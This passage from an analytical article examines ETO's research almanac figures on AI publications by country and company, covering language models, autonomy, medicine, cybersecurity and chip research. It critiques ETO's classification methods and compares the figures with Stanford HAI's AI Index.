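| Robotics: Japan | 7% | 1% | 7.5 | 3% | 5% |

The last column, which ETO does not publish, shows a country's top-cited articles as a share of all its articles. For a whole topic, this share is 10% by definition.

### Why the measures rank countries differently

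China has more top-cited AI articles than the United States because it publishes far more, even though a larger share of American articles are top-cited. In robotics, Japan ranks third by total articles, with 16,996, but eighth by top-cited articles, with 792. The United Kingdom published 10,977 robotics articles and ranks third by top-cited articles, with 2,054.

Citations per article is an average, so a few very highly cited papers can raise it a lot, but each adds only one to a country's count of top-cited articles. As on the safety page, the average also disadvantages countries whose output is growing fast, such as China and India.

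Which country leads also depends on the cut-off for "top-cited". China leads in the Almanac's top tenth. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a much smaller group, the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. The United States was slightly ahead in that group for 2024, with 46 publications by American authors and 41 by Chinese authors.

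In the 2017–2022 edition, the United States led China in top-cited AI articles too, by 36% to 31%. Since then, China's share has risen by two points and the American share has fallen by twelve. Much of that fall is probably due to the same data changes that lowered the American share of safety research. The direction of the change is more credible because Stanford HAI also found it in a different dataset, in which 64 of the top 100 publications from 2021 had American authors and 33 had Chinese authors.

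Computer vision makes up 44% of China's AI articles and 24% of American ones. Robotics makes up about 14% in both countries, although ETO found a somewhat greater Chinese focus on robotics in the 2017–2022 data.

### Language models

ETO counts more than 130,000 articles published from 2019 to 2024 on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The number published per year grew 886% from 2019 to 2024, a nearly tenfold increase.

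ETO credits China with 37,377 of these articles (29%) and the United States with 19,925 (15%). The gap is much smaller among top-cited articles, where China has 3,128 and the United States has 2,837. The ten leading countries have only 66% of the top-cited articles, compared with 95% for AI overall. More than 4,300 top-cited articles must therefore come from smaller producers or have no recorded country. That is about fifteen times the difference between China and the United States, so the figures are not enough to tell which of them is ahead.

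Missing country data may also distort the growth figures. Nine of the ten leading countries grew more slowly than the field as a whole, including China at 691% and the United States at 288%. India grew faster, at 1,079%, but produces too few articles to make up the difference, so the number of articles not attributed to these ten countries must have grown by more than 886%. Either smaller producers expanded extremely quickly or a growing share of articles has no recorded country, in which case the growth figures for individual countries are too low.

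ETO uses a language model to find these articles. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, describe the method, which has three steps:

1. ETO takes the articles that its classifiers have already tagged as AI.
2. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, reads each title and abstract and writes a one-sentence summary of the work's motivation, problem and methods.
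3. A second prompt asks the model to decide from that summary whether the article is relevant to the development of language models, to chip design and fabrication, or to neither.

This approach needs no labelled training examples. Staff labelled a small set of papers while writing the prompts and a larger random sample to test them. For language models, precision was 0.88 and recall was 1.0, well above the safety classifier's precision of 0.73 and recall of 0.80. About one in eight of the selected articles was wrongly included, and the method missed none of the relevant articles in the sample. Aiken and colleagues do not say how many relevant articles the sample contained. If there were 30, the method could still miss up to about a tenth of the relevant articles across the whole database.

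Their brief, published in December 2024, counted 58,764 articles on language-model development since 2010. The newer count of 130,000 is more than twice as high, though it covers fewer years. Part of the gap arises because the brief came out before the data for 2024 were complete. But if output grew at a steady rate, about 51,000 of the 130,000 articles date from 2024. That leaves 79,000 for 2019–2023, a third more than the brief found for the whole period since 2010. ETO's documentation still describes the same model and the same two prompts, and its announcement of the new total gives no reason for the increase, so the two counts should not be read as a trend.

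### Autonomy, medicine and the three-subject rule

The new autonomy page covers self-driving technology and systems in which several agents work together. ETO counts roughly 23,000 articles on autonomy for 2019–2024 and reports growth of 165%. China has 4,355 articles, 590 of them top-cited, and the United States has 3,989, with 595 top-cited. China's output grew by 268% and America's by 28%, so China's lead in recent years is larger than the six-year totals suggest.

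Medicine is an exception to China's dominance. On the AI + medicine page, ETO lists 38,791 articles from the United States (21%), 28,805 from China (15%) and 27,572 from India (15%). The American lead is wider among top-cited articles, where the United States has 32% and China 20%. Harvard University has the most articles, followed by Stanford University and the Mayo Clinic, a group of American hospitals. Medicine accounts for about 15% of American AI articles but only 6% of Chinese ones.

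ETO says there are nearly 200,000 AI + medicine articles, and that roughly 10% of AI research therefore has a medical application. This figure is less precise than it sounds, because ETO assigns each article the three disciplines its text most resembles, out of 19 broad disciplines that include medicine. To measure the resemblance, ETO converts the text of Wikipedia articles for each discipline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares it with an embedding of the research article.

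Every article gets three disciplines, however weak the third match is. Adding up the totals for all 19 disciplines would count each article three times, so the average discipline has a share of about 16%. A paper that presents a general method for classifying images and tests it on X-rays, among other things, might best match computer science, mathematics and medicine. It would then count towards medicine even though it wasn't meant to solve a medical problem. The rule can also leave out relevant work. A paper on a surgical robot wouldn't count towards medicine if it matched computer science, engineering and physics better.

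ETO presumably counts an article as AI + medicine if it has the AI tag and medicine is one of its three disciplines. The 10% would then mean that medicine is among the three closest matches for a tenth of AI articles. If the medical connection were incidental in a quarter of those, the share with a real medical application would be about 7.5%, not counting any articles the rule missed. ETO says the 10% is larger than the share of many of AI's most-discussed subfields, but that comparison is shaky because a computer vision or robotics classifier can leave an article untagged, while the subject model always assigns three disciplines. Comparisons between countries within medicine are safer, since the same rule applies to all of them.

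### Cybersecurity and chips

ETO's cybersecurity page covers research on subjects such as cryptography, blockchain and the security of machine-learning systems. The shares ETO gives for 2019–2024 imply a total of about 257,000 articles, with 18% from China, 17% from India and 14% from the United States. Among top-cited articles, the United States is second with 23%, behind China with 26% and ahead of India with 13%. American output grew by 1% and India's by 87%. Two narrower pages cover the use of AI in cybersecurity. China leads on the AI + cybersecurity page with 19% to America's 17%, and India leads on the AI + cyber defense page with 23%.

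The chip page covers published research on designing and manufacturing semiconductors. ETO finds this research with the same two prompts, but sends Gemini only articles with chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science among their three disciplines. In the 2024 tests, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.73.

The latest chip figures are hard to believe. ETO's *The state of global chip research* reported about 475,000 articles for 2018–2023, with growth of 8%. The shares on ETO's current chip page imply only about 95,000 for 2019–2024, and the page shows output falling in all ten leading countries, by 25% in China and up to 77% in Russia. The count for the Chinese Academy of Sciences fell from 14,387 articles in the earlier edition to 748 in the current one. The two editions share five of their six years, so a real decline in research can't explain the difference.

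One possible cause is that ETO changed its subject model in 2025, which could have removed articles before they reached Gemini, though ETO has not said that it did. The selection seems to have become narrower. Research on materials such as graphene was prominent among the most-cited articles in the earlier edition, whereas top-cited articles from the leading countries now average only about 14 to 22 citations. IMEC, a Belgian chip research centre, has also entered the top five organisations. The total and the growth rates are not a reliable guide to chip research until ETO explains the drop.

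### Patents and companies

In the 2017–2022 edition, ETO found that patents cited 7% of AI articles, compared with 3% of articles in all fields. We would expect some difference, because "all fields" includes subjects such as history that inventors rarely cite. In the same edition, 7% of AI articles and 3% of all articles had authors from companies. In the 2018–2023 edition, ETO found that 8% of natural language processing articles had authors from companies.

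Companies are most prominent on the language models page. According to the current company tables, the ten leading companies on each page account for at most 5.6% of articles on language models, 1.8% on computer vision, 1.5% on AI overall and 0.8% on robotics. These percentages are upper limits because they are calculated by adding up each company's articles, which counts an article by two of the companies twice. Microsoft ranks sixth among all organisations for language models, with 1,418 articles, and Alibaba ranks tenth, whereas no company is in the top ten for AI overall, computer vision or robotics.

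The companies with the most articles are not always the best known for AI. Honda leads in robotics with 288 articles, and the German manufacturer Siemens leads in medicine with 267. State Grid, China's main electricity utility, is seventh for AI overall with 1,834 articles, which average 10.4 citations, compared with 168.5 for Google's 4,575 articles. On the autonomy page, ETO lists DeepMind (29 articles) separately from Google (86).

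Stanford HAI's figures provide a partial check on industry's role. It attributed 11.5% of AI publications with known affiliations to industry in 2024, up from 7.1% for 2023 in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Academia's share fell from 84.9% to 68.1% over the same period, but such an abrupt change probably has more to do with the data than with research moving into companies. Publication counts also understate industry's part in building AI, since companies alone produced over 90% of the notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

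Patents are distributed differently among countries than patent citations are. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and attributes 74% to China and 12% to the United States.

### The Almanac and the AI Index

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, the highest annual figure in its series. The Almanac's country shares imply about 1.85 million articles over six years, an average of 308,000 a year, which is about a fifth more than the AI Index's 2024 count.

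The main reason is that Stanford HAI searches a narrower set of publications. It uses only OpenAlex, one of the Almanac's several sources, and considers only publications that OpenAlex labels as computer science. It then uses software to match their titles and abstracts to a catalogue of computer science topics. ETO's classifiers, which were trained on arXiv data, can select articles from any discipline. A hospital study that uses AI to read scans could therefore count in the Almanac but not in the AI Index. Stanford HAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its method may miss AI work in fields such as the social sciences.

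The two sources agree more closely on how countries compare. They use the same rule for crediting papers to countries. For 2024, Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of publications to China and 7.3% to the United States, a ratio of 2.4. The Almanac's ratio is 1.8 over all six years, but it would be about 2.2 for 2024 alone if each country's output grew steadily.

Missing affiliations affect both sources. In the AI Index, the share of publications with no known country rose from 20.7% for 2023 to 39.3% for 2024, which Stanford HAI thinks likely reflects changes in metadata coverage. China's share of all publications fell from 23.2% to 17.8%, and the US share fell from 9.2% to 7.3%. Among publications with a known country, China's share stayed at 29% and the US share at 12%.
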